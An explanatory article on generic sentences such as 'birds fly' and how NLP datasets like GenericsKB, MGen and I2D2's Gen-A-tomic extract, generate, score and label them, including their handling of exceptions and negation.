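# Datasets of Generic Sentences and Their Exceptions in Natural-Language Processing

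## What generic sentences are and why it is hard to label them true or false

A generic sentence, or generic, generalizes about a kind of thing without specifying how many members of that kind the claim covers. For example, "ravens are black" is a generic about the kind ravens. The subject of an English generic is usually a bare plural, a plural noun with no article or quantifier, such as "tigers" in "tigers have stripes", but "a tiger has stripes" and "the tiger has stripes" can express the same generalization. A quantified sentence also generalizes, but it contains a word for how many or how often, as in "most ravens are black" or "tigers usually have stripes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives a test for telling the two apart. "Most ravens are black" is a sensible answer to the question "how many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" is not.

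Every known human language has generics, according to Cohen's *Genericity* (2022), and people use them constantly to share what they know about the world. Researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, have therefore collected millions of them as a source of everyday knowledge, in resources such as GenericsKB (2020). They have also paired some generics, such as "birds can fly", with instantiations, where the generic holds ("owls can fly"), and exceptions, where it fails ("penguins can't fly"). Anyone who builds such a collection has to decide which generics are true enough to keep, which is surprisingly hard.

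### Why counting does not settle the matter

People accept "lions have manes" but reject "lions are male". Yet Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* that more lions are male than have manes, since male cubs have no mane. People also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although Tessler and Goodman (2019) note in *The Language of Generalization* that only a tiny fraction of mosquitoes do. By contrast, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give "Canadians are right-handed" as a generic that is false even though it is true of most Canadians.

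An obvious remedy is to put a quantifier in front of each sentence and check the new sentence against the facts. The table shows the results.

| Sentence | Share of the kind with the property | Do people accept the generic? | With "all" | With "most" | With "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers are striped | nearly all | yes | false | true | true |
| Lions have manes | mature males only | yes | false | false | true |
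| Lions are male | about half | no | false | false | true |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | a tiny fraction | yes | false | false | true |
| Canadians are right-handed | most | no | false | true | true |
| Books are paperbacks | over 80% | no | false | true | true |

An annotator who read each sentence as if it began with "all" would reject the true sentences about tigers, manes and mosquitoes. With "some", the annotator would accept every sentence, including the false one about lions being male. "Most" gives the right label for the tiger and male-lion sentences but the wrong label for every other row.

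A generic can sound false even when the matching "all" sentence is true, so it is not simply a weaker claim. Tessler and Goodman repeat an example of Cohen's in which all nine justices of the US Supreme Court happen to have even social security numbers. "All Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would then be true, but "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would still sound false. The generic seems to be a claim about what justices are like, and a coincidence does not support that claim, even if it holds for every justice.

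Some theorists have tried to defend the counting approach by restricting the group being counted. On their proposal, "ducks lay eggs" is about female ducks, most of which lay eggs. But the same restriction should also make "ducks are female" true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reviews experimental evidence against the proposal. Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone (2010) compared a kind in which only one sex has a property with a kind in which half the members have it regardless of sex. If people restricted the generic to one sex, they should find that it fits the first kind better, but participants showed no such preference. Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2012) told people that Quacky is a duck and found them more willing to agree that Quacky lays eggs than that Quacky is female, though the same people gave similar estimates of how many ducks lay eggs and how many are female. However,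 Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and Stockall (2013) report some evidence for restriction, so the question remains open.

### Prevalence and cue validity

Prevalence, one of two quantities that come up throughout this literature, is the share of a kind's members that have a given feature. Tessler and Goodman write it as a conditional probability, P(*f* | *k*), the probability that something has feature *f* given that it belongs to kind *k*. By this they mean a person's belief about how likely the next member they meet is to have the feature, which can differ from the actual share among existing members.

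Cue validity is the reverse probability, which is how likely a thing with the property is to belong to the kind, among comparable things. An animal with a mane is quite probably a lion, so manes have high cue validity for lions. Maleness has low cue validity because knowing that an animal is male is almost no help in identifying its species. An insect that carries malaria is almost certainly a mosquito, even though few mosquitoes carry it. Right-handedness is common among Canadians, but a right-handed person is no more likely than anyone else to be Canadian.

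Ryu and colleagues (2022) measured both by asking people directly. For "ducks lay eggs", the prevalence question was how likely a duck is to lay eggs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The cue-validity question was how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck, on a scale from −3 to +3. Other participants rated how acceptable the generic was, also from −3 to +3. For the 64 sentences that attribute a feature to a kind, Abassy and colleagues refitted the regression and recovered the published equation:

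A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Here A is acceptability, P prevalence and C cue validity. The last term makes prevalence matter less as cue validity rises. When hardly any member has the property (P is about 0), the equation gives roughly +0.5, on the accepting side, for a cue validity of +2, and −1.8 for a cue validity of 0. When P is 100, the two predictions are close, at about 2.5 and 2.2. These predictions fit the mosquito and tiger examples well.

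The equation does not fit the generic about Canadians. With a prevalence of 90 and a cue validity of 0, it gives about +1.8, a clear acceptance, and lowering cue validity to −2 still gives about +1.3. Prevalence and cue validity together account for 55% of the variance in people's ratings of these sentences, and psychologists have proposed several other influences. In *Conceptual distinctions amongst generics* (2013), Prasada and colleagues tested prevalence, cue validity and normalcy as grounds for accepting a generic, and separated properties that are characteristic of a kind from properties that are merely common in it. People accept both that tigers have stripes and that mosquitoes carry malaria, but they see only having stripes as one aspect of being the kind of animal in question.

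The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has suggested that danger also matters, because it is useful to know that a mosquito might infect you even if few do. She also suggests that people reject "Canadians are right-handed" and "Books are paperbacks" because accepting them would mean overlooking left-handed Canadians and hardback books, which have an equally definite property of their own. A mosquito without malaria, by contrast, simply lacks something. This explanation is neat but needs more experimental testing.

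### Sentences that only look generic

People have to recognize a generic before they can judge whether it is true, and grammatical form alone doesn't identify one. *MGEN* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Tigers are in the front lawn", which has the same form as the generic "tigers are striped" but means that some particular tigers are on the grass. Linguists call this the existential reading.

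Two tests help distinguish a generic sentence such as "tigers are striped" from a non-generic one such as "tigers are on the lawn". The first is to replace the subject with a broader category. If tigers are on the lawn, then animals are on the lawn, but "animals are striped" does not follow from "tigers are striped". The second is to insert "usually", which barely changes the meaning of "tigers are striped" but makes the lawn sentence say that tigers are regularly there, rather than that some are there now.

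The predicate often indicates which reading is meant. The linguist Greg Carlson observed in 1977 that a bare plural tends to have a generic reading with lasting properties (being intelligent, knowing French) and an existential one with passing states (being drunk, being on the lawn). Some sentences don't fit this pattern neatly. "Blue arrows indicate acceleration", another example from Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues, describes nothing temporary, but it is almost certainly about the arrows in one diagram, and a reader needs the surrounding page to be sure.

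Some generic sentences, such as "dinosaurs are extinct," describe a kind as a whole. A single dinosaur cannot go extinct, so it makes no sense to look for individual dinosaurs that fit or break the claim. Most work on exceptions concerns the other sort of generic, which linguists call characterizing and which attributes a property to the members of a kind.

### Two views of what a generic means

On the standard view in linguistics, a generic contains a quantifier that nobody pronounces. Theorists call it GEN and give it a role like that of "usually" or "always". Kirkpatrick and Sterken write "a lion has a tail" like this:

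Gen[*x*] (lion(*x*); ∃*y* [tail(*y*) ∧ has(*x*, *y*)])

The first part inside the brackets picks out the things under discussion, and the second gives the property, which is that *x* has some *y* that is a tail. GEN links the two, so the whole formula means roughly "if *x* is a lion, then, typically, *x* has a tail".

The word "typically" is hard to define. One family of theories explains it through normality, so "lions have tails" is true when each lion would have a tail if things went normally for it. But "mosquitoes carry malaria" seems true even though carrying malaria is hardly normal for a mosquito. Cohen's theory uses probability instead. It counts a generic as true if more than half the relevant members of a kind have the property, or if they have it more often than members of comparable kinds do. This makes the mosquito sentence true, but Leslie objects that it also makes "humans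 are autistic" true, since autism is more common in humans than in other mammals.

Tessler and Goodman keep the idea of a threshold but don't fix its value. "Some" requires a prevalence above 0, "most" a prevalence above 0.5, and a generic a prevalence above some value θ that the listener infers from background knowledge. In most animal kinds almost no members lay eggs, and in a few about half do, so "robins lay eggs" greatly changes a listener's estimate of how many robins lay eggs. "Robins are female" hardly changes the estimate of how many are female, because about half of nearly every animal kind is female. Tessler and Goodman report that their model's predictions match people's judgments very closely.

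Leslie holds that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, which children have before they master words like "all" and "most", rather than a quantity. Her view allows for a silent operator in the grammar, but not one that works as a quantifier. Some of the evidence comes from children, who use generics by about 30 months and, as preschoolers, often treat sentences with "all" or "some" as if they were generics. Adults make a similar mistake, and many accept "all ducks lay eggs" even though they know drakes don't. People also tend to remember quantified sentences as generics, and seldom the reverse. If generics are the default, that would explain why languages rarely if ever have a dedicated word for GEN. These findings show that generics are easy for people, but they fall well short of showing what generics mean. Leslie also co-wrote the encyclopedia entry that lays out much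 of this evidence.

The dispute continues, and Calderón and colleagues argued in 2026 that no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning. Neither view gives annotators a rule, so dataset builders have mostly relied on people's intuitions about individual sentences.

### From triples to sentences

Engineers were interested in generics before the large collections existed. A program that answers questions needs a knowledge base, a store of facts that software can search. Well-known knowledge bases such as Freebase held facts about named individuals, such as where a person lives or which country a city is in. They held few general facts, such as what thermometers are for.

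Two earlier resources covered some of the same material. WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton University in the 1980s, groups synonyms and links them by relations such as "is a kind of", which connects "gerbil" to "rodent". ConceptNet is a network of everyday facts that grew out of an MIT project in which volunteers typed in commonsense statements. It links short phrases by a fixed set of relations, as in (bird, CapableOf, fly). An entry like this, with two terms and a relation between them, is called a triple. Triples are compact, and a program can chain them without parsing English.

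A triple such as (butterfly, pollinate, flower) leaves out a good deal, including how many butterflies pollinate flowers. In *Knowledge Completion for Generics using Guided Tensor Factorization*, Sedghi and Sabharwal (2018) labeled such triples "all", "some" or "none", so that all cats have whiskers, some cats live in homes and no cats eat bears. They chose this scheme explicitly to avoid the philosophical debate about generics. However, it gives "ducks lay eggs" and "ducks are female" the same label, "some", and so doesn't capture the difference people hear between them.

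A program that chains triples will infer from "a penguin is a bird" and "birds can fly" that penguins can fly, unless it treats the second fact as a default that more specific information can override.

A full sentence can also carry conditions that a triple drops. For example, MGen, a collection that Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues built, includes a generic stating that soybeans contain a substance that inhibits a digestive enzyme, but that cooking can destroy this substance. A triple would probably omit the part about cooking. Even a full sentence can be hard to judge without its context. The philosopher Rachel Sterken gives the example "cats are black", which sounds false as a lesson about cats but fine as a pupil's answer when a teacher asks what colours cats come in.

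Labeling stored generics correctly is especially important because people interpret them as strong claims. In experiments with invented animals, people often accepted a generic when told that 50%, 30% or even 10% of the animals had the property. When they heard the generic first and had to estimate the percentage, they often answered as high as 100%. A knowledge base can therefore include a generic that holds for only some members of a group, and readers may assume it holds for nearly all of them.

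### How to read the scores

No team can check millions of sentences by hand, so the builders train classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort items into categories from examples people have labelled. A classifier usually gives each item a score between 0 and 1, and the builders keep items that score above a chosen cut-off. What a classifier learns depends on the labels, so one trained to tell generics from other sentences will accept "ravens are white", which is generic but false. Removing such sentences requires a second classifier, trained on labels for truth.

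Precision is the share of kept items that are right. If a classifier keeps 200 sentences and people judge 160 of them true, its precision is 80%, the same as that of Sedghi and Sabharwal's starting knowledge bases. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision but also discards more good sentences, which lowers recall, the share of all good sentences that the classifier keeps.

Precision depends on people's verdicts, so it matters whether people agree. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead when one answer dominates. Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of sentences true. Even if they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which has nothing to do with the Cohen who writes on generics, corrects for this:

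κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two annotators agree on 91% of the sentences, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so 0.5 is middling, even though 91% agreement sounds high.

A low kappa usually makes researchers suspect careless annotators or vague instructions. With generics, the cause may also be that two careful people understand "ducks lay eggs" but disagree about whether to call it true.

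## Extracting generic sentences from text

Researchers who want millions of generics can generate them with a language model or search for them in existing text. The advantage of searching is that a person thought each sentence worth writing. But generics are a small share of ordinary prose, and they often have the same grammar as statements about particular things, such as "tigers are on the lawn".

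In *GenericsKB*, Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) describe the first large collection of generics taken from real text. They began with about 1.7 billion sentences, discarded all but 3.4 million, and then trained a classifier to score how well each remaining sentence stated a useful general truth.

### Sources and cleaning

The sentences came from three corpora. The Waterloo corpus, by far the largest, is 280 gigabytes of English text that Charles Clarke of the University of Waterloo gathered from .edu websites in 2001. SimpleWikipedia is the simple-English edition of Wikipedia. The ARC corpus consists of science and general sentences released with the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a question-answering test.

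| Corpus | Original sentences | After cleaning | After the rules | Share of cleaned sentences that passed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterloo | 1.7 billion | 500 million | 3.1 million | 0.6% |
| SimpleWikipedia | 900,000 | 790,000 | 13,000 | 1.6% |
| ARC | 14 million | 6.2 million | 338,000 | 5.5% |
| Total | 1.7 billion | 513 million | 3.4 million | 0.7% |

The counts are approximate, so the columns don't add up exactly.

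Web text often contains computer code, links, email addresses and passages in other languages. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues removed these using pattern matching, limits on sentence length and a language detector, and repaired garbled characters with a software library. Cleaning removed about 70% of the Waterloo sentences but only about 12% of those from SimpleWikipedia, which was already tidier.

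About one in 18 cleaned ARC sentences passed the rules, compared with one in 160 from Waterloo (last column). This difference is expected, since the ARC corpus was chosen for science and science writing is largely about kinds. Waterloo still supplied about nine in ten of the candidates because it is much bigger.

### The 27 rules

Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues wrote 27 rules by hand and kept only sentences that satisfied all of them. The corpus was huge and repetitive, so they were willing to lose many good sentences to keep the rest clean.

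Eleven of the rules filter out leftover unwanted text. A sentence must start with a capital letter, end with a full stop (two separate rules check this), contain at least one word and be at most 100 characters long. It must not contain a digit, two or more hyphens, two full stops in a row, "www", ".com" or any word from a list that includes "copyright".

To filter out sentences that depend on earlier text, three rules remove those that begin with a conjunction, those that begin with a determiner such as "a" or "the", and those that contain a personal pronoun such as "he" or "she". The pronoun rule evidently doesn't cover "they", which appears in many of the remaining sentences.

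Seven rules concern the main verb. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, finds the root, which is the word on which the rest of the sentence depends. The root must be a verb with a noun somewhere before it. It can't be in the past tense, as in "ate", or a present participle, as in "is running". A past participle is allowed only in a present-tense passive, as in "holes are used by small buck". The rules also exclude sentences that begin with a verb, which removes commands such as "wash your hands".

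Three more rules use WordNet and a program that labels names. Any proper name must be in WordNet and have a permitted label, such as place, event, language or law. No permitted label covers people, companies or nationalities, so "Canadians are right-handed" would probably fail. The third rule drops a sentence if the parser's part of speech for its key term doesn't match WordNet's.

Two rules ban negations and modal verbs such as "could" and "should". The last of the 27 rules handles quantifiers such as "all" and "some". If a sentence starts with a quantifier, the program records the word, removes it and tests the rest. For example, "All tigers are striped" passes if "tigers are striped" does, and the collection keeps the full sentence.

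The table shows what happens to seven sentences under these rules.

| Sentence | Is it generic? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tigers have stripes. | yes | passes |
| The tiger has stripes. | yes | rejected: starts with a determiner |
| Dinosaurs laid eggs. | yes | rejected: past-tense root |
| Insects have 6 legs. | yes | rejected: contains a digit |
| Penguins don't fly. | yes | rejected: contains a negation |
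| Tigers are sleeping on the lawn. | no | rejected: the root is a present participle |
| Meals are on the third floor. | no | passes |

Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues use the sentence about meals, which has the same grammar as a generic, to explain why they needed a classifier as well.

Four of the five rejected sentences are good generics. The team's reliance on repetition is a fair defence for rejecting three of them, but not for rejecting the penguin sentence. A corpus of half a billion sentences probably also includes "tigers have stripes" and "insects have six legs", and it might even include a present-tense version of "dinosaurs laid eggs".

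### Negations and modals

The extraction rules for GenericsKB exclude any sentence with a negation anywhere in it, such as "penguins don't fly", "penguins cannot fly" and "birds lay eggs, but mammals don't". Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues give no reason for excluding negation.

The ban matters because people usually state exceptions in the negative. Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Penguins Don't Fly* that commonsense knowledge bases rarely list the exceptions to their generics, and the filtering rule in GenericsKB guarantees that most of the obvious ones are missing. A program can't infer the exceptions from missing sentences either. GenericsKB may lack a sentence saying that penguins fly because penguins don't fly, or because nobody wrote that sentence on a page in the corpus.

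Some negative information can get past the rule if it is worded affirmatively. For example, Hugging Face's *SA Generics*, a set of animal sentences released with a 2026 doctoral thesis under a licence inherited from GenericsKB, includes "penguins lack flight feathers". This is useful, but it isn't a direct exception to "birds fly", because a program would also have to know that birds need flight feathers to fly.

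The ban on modals raises a similar problem. "Can" is a modal, so the rule as written should remove "birds can fly", probably the most familiar example in this literature, although the modals that Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues list as examples are "could", "would" and "should". The released data are at least consistent with a ban on "can". In *generics kb*, a copy of the data on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, the entries for each kind are in alphabetical order. The aardvark entries go straight from "Aardvarks are very gentle animals" to "Aardvarks dig burrows", with none beginning "Aardvarks can". The collection has more than 90 sentences about aardvarks, many of them about digging, so its sources probably included some sentences about what aardvarks can do.

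The evidence is mixed, though, because Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues use "storms can produce lightning" and "lightning can start fires" to illustrate how two sentences from a corpus can explain an answer. They may have made the pair up, or the rule may have missed some uses of "can". Extraction probably removed "birds can fly" and most other claims about abilities, while allowing "birds fly".

### What an entry contains

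Each entry gives the term (the kind that the sentence is about), any quantifier, the classifier's score and the name of the source. In a full example from Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues, the sentence is "Most trees add one new ring for each year of growth", the term is "tree", the quantifier is "most" and the score is 0.35. The text before the sentence is about the tool foresters use to take a core from a trunk, and the text after it is about the study of growth rings.

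The data have separate fields for quantifiers of number, such as "all" and "most", and of frequency, such as "usually" and "often". A sentence can have both, as in "All bats sometimes fly". Anyone who reuses the sentences needs to keep those words. SA Generics contains "birds nest high, others on the ground" and "birds have more feathers than others", which make sense only if they originally began with "some". Somebody seems to have removed that word, turning claims about some birds into garbled claims about birds in general.

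Separate files for Waterloo and SimpleWikipedia contain up to five sentences of context on either side of each sentence. ARC has no such file. Hugging Face's *GenericsKB* documentation lists 3,666,725 rows for the Waterloo file, more than the 3,433,000 in the complete collection. Repeated sentences might account for the difference, but the documentation doesn't explain it.

Some entries lack context that would help a reader interpret them. One SimpleWikipedia entry begins "Sepsis happens when the bacterium enters the blood", but its context fields are empty. Its identifier shows that it comes from the page on bubonic plague, so "the bacterium" is the one that causes plague. Without the identifier, the sentence looks like a general definition of sepsis. The classifier gave it a high score of 0.84.

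The collection also contains near-duplicates. "Aardvarks eat mostly ants and termites" appears once from SimpleWikipedia and again from ARC with a stray space before the full stop. The collection therefore has more sentences than distinct facts, though nobody has published an estimate of how many more.

### Sentences made from triples

Most people who use the data use or start from a smaller version, GenericsKB-Best. It has 1,020,868 sentences, of which 774,621 are extracted sentences that scored above 0.23. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues synthesized the other 246,247, about a quarter, from triples in WordNet, ConceptNet and the Allen Institute's TupleKB.

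For each term already in GenericsKB-Best, a program looked up the term's triples and turned them into short sentences. For example, a triple linking "aardvark" to "mammal" became "Aardvarks are mammals". Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues say they took four relations from ConceptNet (what a thing is, what parts it has, where it is and what people use it for) and two from WordNet (what a thing is and what parts it has). Many words in WordNet have several senses, and the program used only the most frequent sense of each.

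The synthesized sentences vary in quality. They make up nearly half of the first 100 rows of GenericsKB-Best, where almost all of them are about aardvarks. Some are fine, such as "Aardvarks eat termites", but others retain database notation, as in "Aardvark isa mammal" and "Aardvarks has-part claws". WordNet's data on body parts produces "Aardvarks have (part) cell membranes", which is true of any animal, and "Aardvarks have (part) corpi", which contains a program's wrong guess at the plural of "corpus". TupleKB contributes "Aardvarks eat first solid food". ConceptNet contributes "Aardvarks are capable of burrows", even though capability isn't among the four relations the team lists.

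The last row suggests how claims about ability could get in without a modal. It also shows why a synthesized claim may be of little use, since nobody would describe an aardvark that way.

All of these synthesized rows have the maximum score of 1, while the highest score among the extracted aardvark sentences in the same 100 rows is about 0.85. The 1 can't indicate quality, given what the synthesized sentences look like. A researcher who takes the top-scoring rows will get "Aardvarks have (part) corpi" ahead of everything a person wrote. Researchers who want natural English can easily use the source field to exclude the synthesized sentences.

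### MGen's extraction

MGen, which Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues published in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Society for Computation in Linguistics, uses far fewer rules and relies more on the parser. Its text comes from five parts of Zyda, an open, filtered and deduplicated corpus for training language models: RefinedWeb, SlimPajama and the Pile, which are mostly web pages, and peS2o and arXiv, which are academic papers.

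Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues processed 50,534,844 documents, where a document is roughly one web page or one paper. They describe this as 23% of the corpus, but the five parts they list add up to about 1.16 billion documents, which would make the share about 4%.

The program first splits each document into sentences. It then runs a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, and keeps a sentence if one of the first four words is a plural noun or if the sentence starts with one of the quantifiers the team wanted. This crude but fast filter leaves far fewer sentences for the slower grammatical analysis. It misses a few generics that start with long descriptions, such as "large, shallow, seasonally flooded lakes attract birds", where the plural noun is the fifth word.

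Next comes a dependency parse, which links each word to the word it depends on. "Car seats save lives" is a real MGen sentence, and in it "seats" depends on "save" as its subject. A sentence goes through if it meets three conditions:

1. The subject is a plural noun or a plural proper noun.
2. The word that the subject depends on is a verb or an auxiliary. In a sentence such as "tigers are striped", the program treats "are" as the verb.
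3. That verb is in the present tense, the indicative mood and the third person plural.

"Car seats save lives" meets all three conditions, but "the tiger has stripes" fails because its subject is singular. The conditions as listed would also allow "the tigers have stripes". Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues describe the remaining sentences as bare plurals, so they presumably check for an article as well.

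This process produced 16,771,049 candidates, of which 14.3 million had no quantifier. The others had one of 11 quantifiers, either at the start of the sentence ("all", "most", "many", "some", "few", "no") or near the verb ("often", "generally", "typically", "usually", "normally"). An adverb counts as a quantifier only if it modifies the main verb. "Tigers are normally striped" is quantified, but a sentence saying that males have two organs "which are normally kept within the body" is a generic, because "normally" is in the relative clause.

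### How the two designs compare

GenericsKB's rules mostly concern the surface of a sentence, and they reject sentences for features that have little to do with being generic. MGen's conditions follow the definition of a bare-plural generic more closely, but they admit many sentences that aren't generic. For example, "Online master's programs close on May 5th and August 19th" became an MGen candidate because it has a bare plural and a present-tense verb. GenericsKB's ban on digits would have excluded it, whereas MGen relies on a classifier to decide whether such a sentence is generic.

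MGen requires plural subjects, but GenericsKB does not. GenericsKB therefore includes many sentences about substances, illnesses and other things that English treats as singular, such as "Aardvark skin is thick and sparsely haired", while MGen has none. MGen accepts plural names as subjects, so it includes sentences about nationalities and political parties, such as "Democrats are control freaks". GenericsKB's rules on names were likely to remove such sentences.

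MGen also has no 100-character limit, so it can keep generics that state their own conditions. GenericsKB's rules would have excluded MGen's sentence about soybeans and cooking both for its length, 112 characters, and for containing "can".

The difference on negation is smaller than it first appears, because the third condition set by Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues can exclude negated sentences even though they have no rule against them. The condition applies to the verb that the subject depends on. In "penguins don't fly", that verb is the infinitive "fly", while "do" carries the tense. The team describes checking a different word only for sentences like "tigers are striped" and for passives. Read literally, then, the condition removes "penguins don't fly" and, for the same reason, "birds can fly". "Penguins are not able to fly" should pass, because the program checks "are".

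Other negated sentences do get into MGen. The contraction "n't" occurs 36,267 times in its 3.2 million unquantified generics, although the published word count doesn't separate main clauses from later ones. MGen also has 4,121 sentences that start with "no", chosen from 47,146 candidates, whereas GenericsKB's quantifier rule covers only positive quantifiers. MGen is therefore a better source of naturally written exceptions than GenericsKB, but a search for sentences like "penguins don't fly" will probably find few or none.

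The projects also differ in how much surrounding text they keep. GenericsKB-Best keeps an average of 147 words of context for each extracted sentence, while MGen keeps the whole document, which averages more than 5,000 words. The full document makes it easier to interpret sentences that depend on context, such as "cats are black" or a sentence about "the bacterium".

Both collections miss generics that occur inside longer sentences. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues give the example of someone who maintains "that the belief that technology improves education is widely accepted". The generic "technology improves education" is two clauses deep, so a program that checks only the start of a sentence won't find it. Neither team estimated what share of the generics in its sources it had missed, so the counts are weak evidence of how common generics are in English.

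Both teams released the candidates that scored too low for their final selections, so other researchers can apply a different classifier or cut-off. To recover sentences that the grammatical filters had already removed, researchers would have to rerun the extraction on the original text with different rules.

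## Generating generic sentences with a language model

A language model can produce sentences about any concept a researcher chooses, even one that rarely appears in the sources an extraction program uses, but many of the sentences are false or make no sense.

*I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to build Gen-A-tomic, a collection of millions of generics generated with GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The version of GPT-3 that the paper compared it with was about 100 times larger.

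Bhagavatula and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model to see whether it could generate commonsense knowledge without a large teacher. Peter West and colleagues had recently used GPT-3 to generate such knowledge and then trained a smaller model on it. I2D2 stands for "Iterative Imitation and Decoding for Distillation".

GPT-2 XL is bad at generating generic sentences without help. Its output includes "Board games can be placed in one of three categories: Board Games" and "A friendship can be taken away from you in one of three ways", which sound like the openings of web articles. I2D2 therefore controls how each sentence starts and which words can follow, filters the results for truth, and trains GPT-2 XL on the sentences that pass.

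### Concepts and prompts

The team started with 8,500 noun phrases from GenericsKB. They took only phrases with at least five generics, because GenericsKB has many specialized terms, such as "orpiment" (a mineral), that are rarely part of everyday knowledge. They added 1,400 terms for people and manufactured objects from ConceptNet and checked these by hand. They also collected goals, such as "get better at chess", from ProScript and ATOMIC, two datasets about everyday activities.

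I2D2 then extended its list of concepts by giving GPT-3 five at a time and asking for more. This brought the list to 39,000 concepts, of which 26,000 were noun phrases and 13,000 were goals. At most 9,900 of the noun phrases came from GenericsKB and ConceptNet, so GPT-3 must have supplied at least about 16,000. GPT-3 also supplied related concepts, such as "credit card" for "hotel", so that I2D2 could generate sentences connecting two things. I2D2 therefore relied partly on a large model, although GPT-3 wrote none of the generics.

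A program turned each noun phrase into prompts, the openings that GPT-2 XL would complete, using this template:

[Generally | Typically | Usually]? [a | an | the]? noun phrase + relational phrase

The question marks indicate optional parts, and the vertical bars separate alternatives. A relational phrase is the start of a predicate. There were nine for noun phrases from GenericsKB, and more for ConceptNet terms. The nine were: "are", "is", "have", "has", "can", "should", "produces", "may have" and "may be".

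There are four options for the adverb, including none, and four for the article, so each pairing of a noun phrase and a relational phrase has 16 possible prompts. The program kept the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. For a text of *n* words, perplexity is:

exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*wᵢ* | *w₁* … *wᵢ₋₁*) )

Here P(*wᵢ* | *w₁* … *wᵢ₋₁*) is the probability the model gives to each word, given the words before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the word's surprisal, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 250 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 250 equally likely ones.

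The team also discarded any prompt above an upper limit of 250. This removed ungrammatical openings such as "Typically, a hall are planted at" and left 1.6 million prompts, about 41 for each concept.

The team found that starting with an optional adverb ("generally", "typically" or "usually") made GPT-2 XL more likely to produce a general statement than a long narrative. However, a sentence that keeps its adverb is quantified, not generic, so a researcher who wants only generics has to filter out such sentences. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues list these three adverbs as the only quantifiers in Gen-A-tomic.

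Goals had their own prompts, which began "In order to", "Before you", "After you" or "While you". The resulting sentences are mostly about what people do or need to do, so unlike "ravens are black", they aren't generics about a kind. Some goals also made poor prompts. The instructions for human annotators give "In order to have to wait for another day, you will need to make" as an example of an incomplete thought.

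### Constrained decoding

GPT-2 XL generates text one word or word piece at a time, giving each possible continuation a probability at every step. Decoding turns these probabilities into a sentence. Common decoding procedures favour probable continuations, which in a small model are often repetitive, trivial or long-winded.

One remedy would have been to train GPT-2 XL on good generics first. GenericsKB was the only large source of them, and Bhagavatula and colleagues considered it too scientific and not varied enough. They changed the decoding instead, using constrained decoding, which forces or forbids certain words. Their version, NeuroLogic Decoding, came from Ximing Lu and colleagues (2021). For a prompt *x*, it looks for the continuation *y* with the highest value of:

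P(*y* | *x*) − λ Σ (1 − *c*(*y*))

The first term is the probability the model assigns to the continuation. The sum runs over the constraints, and *c*(*y*) is 1 if the continuation satisfies a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Each broken constraint therefore lowers the score by λ, which the researchers set high.

As an invented example, suppose that λ is 0.1. A continuation that has a probability of 0.05 but breaks two constraints has a value of 0.05 − 0.2, or −0.15. A continuation that has a probability of only 0.02 but breaks no constraints has a value of 0.02, so it ranks higher.

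No program can check every possible sentence, so NeuroLogic approximates the best one with beam search. At each step it extends a small number of promising partial sentences, ten in this case, and drops the rest.

I2D2 has four standing constraints.

| Constraint | Words it applies to | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| At most one function word | 14 words, including "in", "on", "of", "for", "at", "the", "a" and "that" | strings of phrases that make a sentence longer and more specific |
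| No connectives | a long list that includes "and", "because", "although", "however", "he", "she", "they", "not" and the digits | extra clauses, stories and lists |
| No repeat of the concept | for example, "board game" | circular sentences |
| No repeat of the relational phrase | for example, "can be" | loops |

The limit on connective words indirectly keeps continuations short, since English sentences usually grow by adding phrases that need a word such as "of" or "in", or clauses that need a word such as "because". It also favors general statements, because the list includes pronouns such as "he" and "she", which stories about particular people need. The team could add a positive constraint too, such as requiring a continuation about hotels to mention credit cards.

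The concept "board game" illustrates these steps. With the relational phrase "should", the template gives prompts such as "A board game should" and "Generally, the board game should". The first probably has the lowest perplexity under GPT-2 XL, so this example assumes that the program keeps it. The model then generates ten continuations. One could be "have at least two players", which incurs no penalty because it has one function word ("at"), no connectives and no repetition. Writing "2" instead of "two" would have broken a constraint. The truth filter then scores the whole sentence, "A board game should have at least two players", which is one of the published examples from Gen-A-tomic.

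GPT-2 XL's unconstrained sentence about three categories would have done badly under these constraints, because "one" and "of" alone exceed the limit on function words and the second "Board Games" repeats the concept.

A penalty makes violations unlikely but not impossible. Bhagavatula and colleagues print ten sentences from Gen-A-tomic about board games and friendship, and two appear to break the limit on function words: "A board game is fun, if you're good at it" and "A friendship is defined by a relationship of mutual respect". Both sentences are reasonable, and the first includes a condition that a stricter system might have left out.

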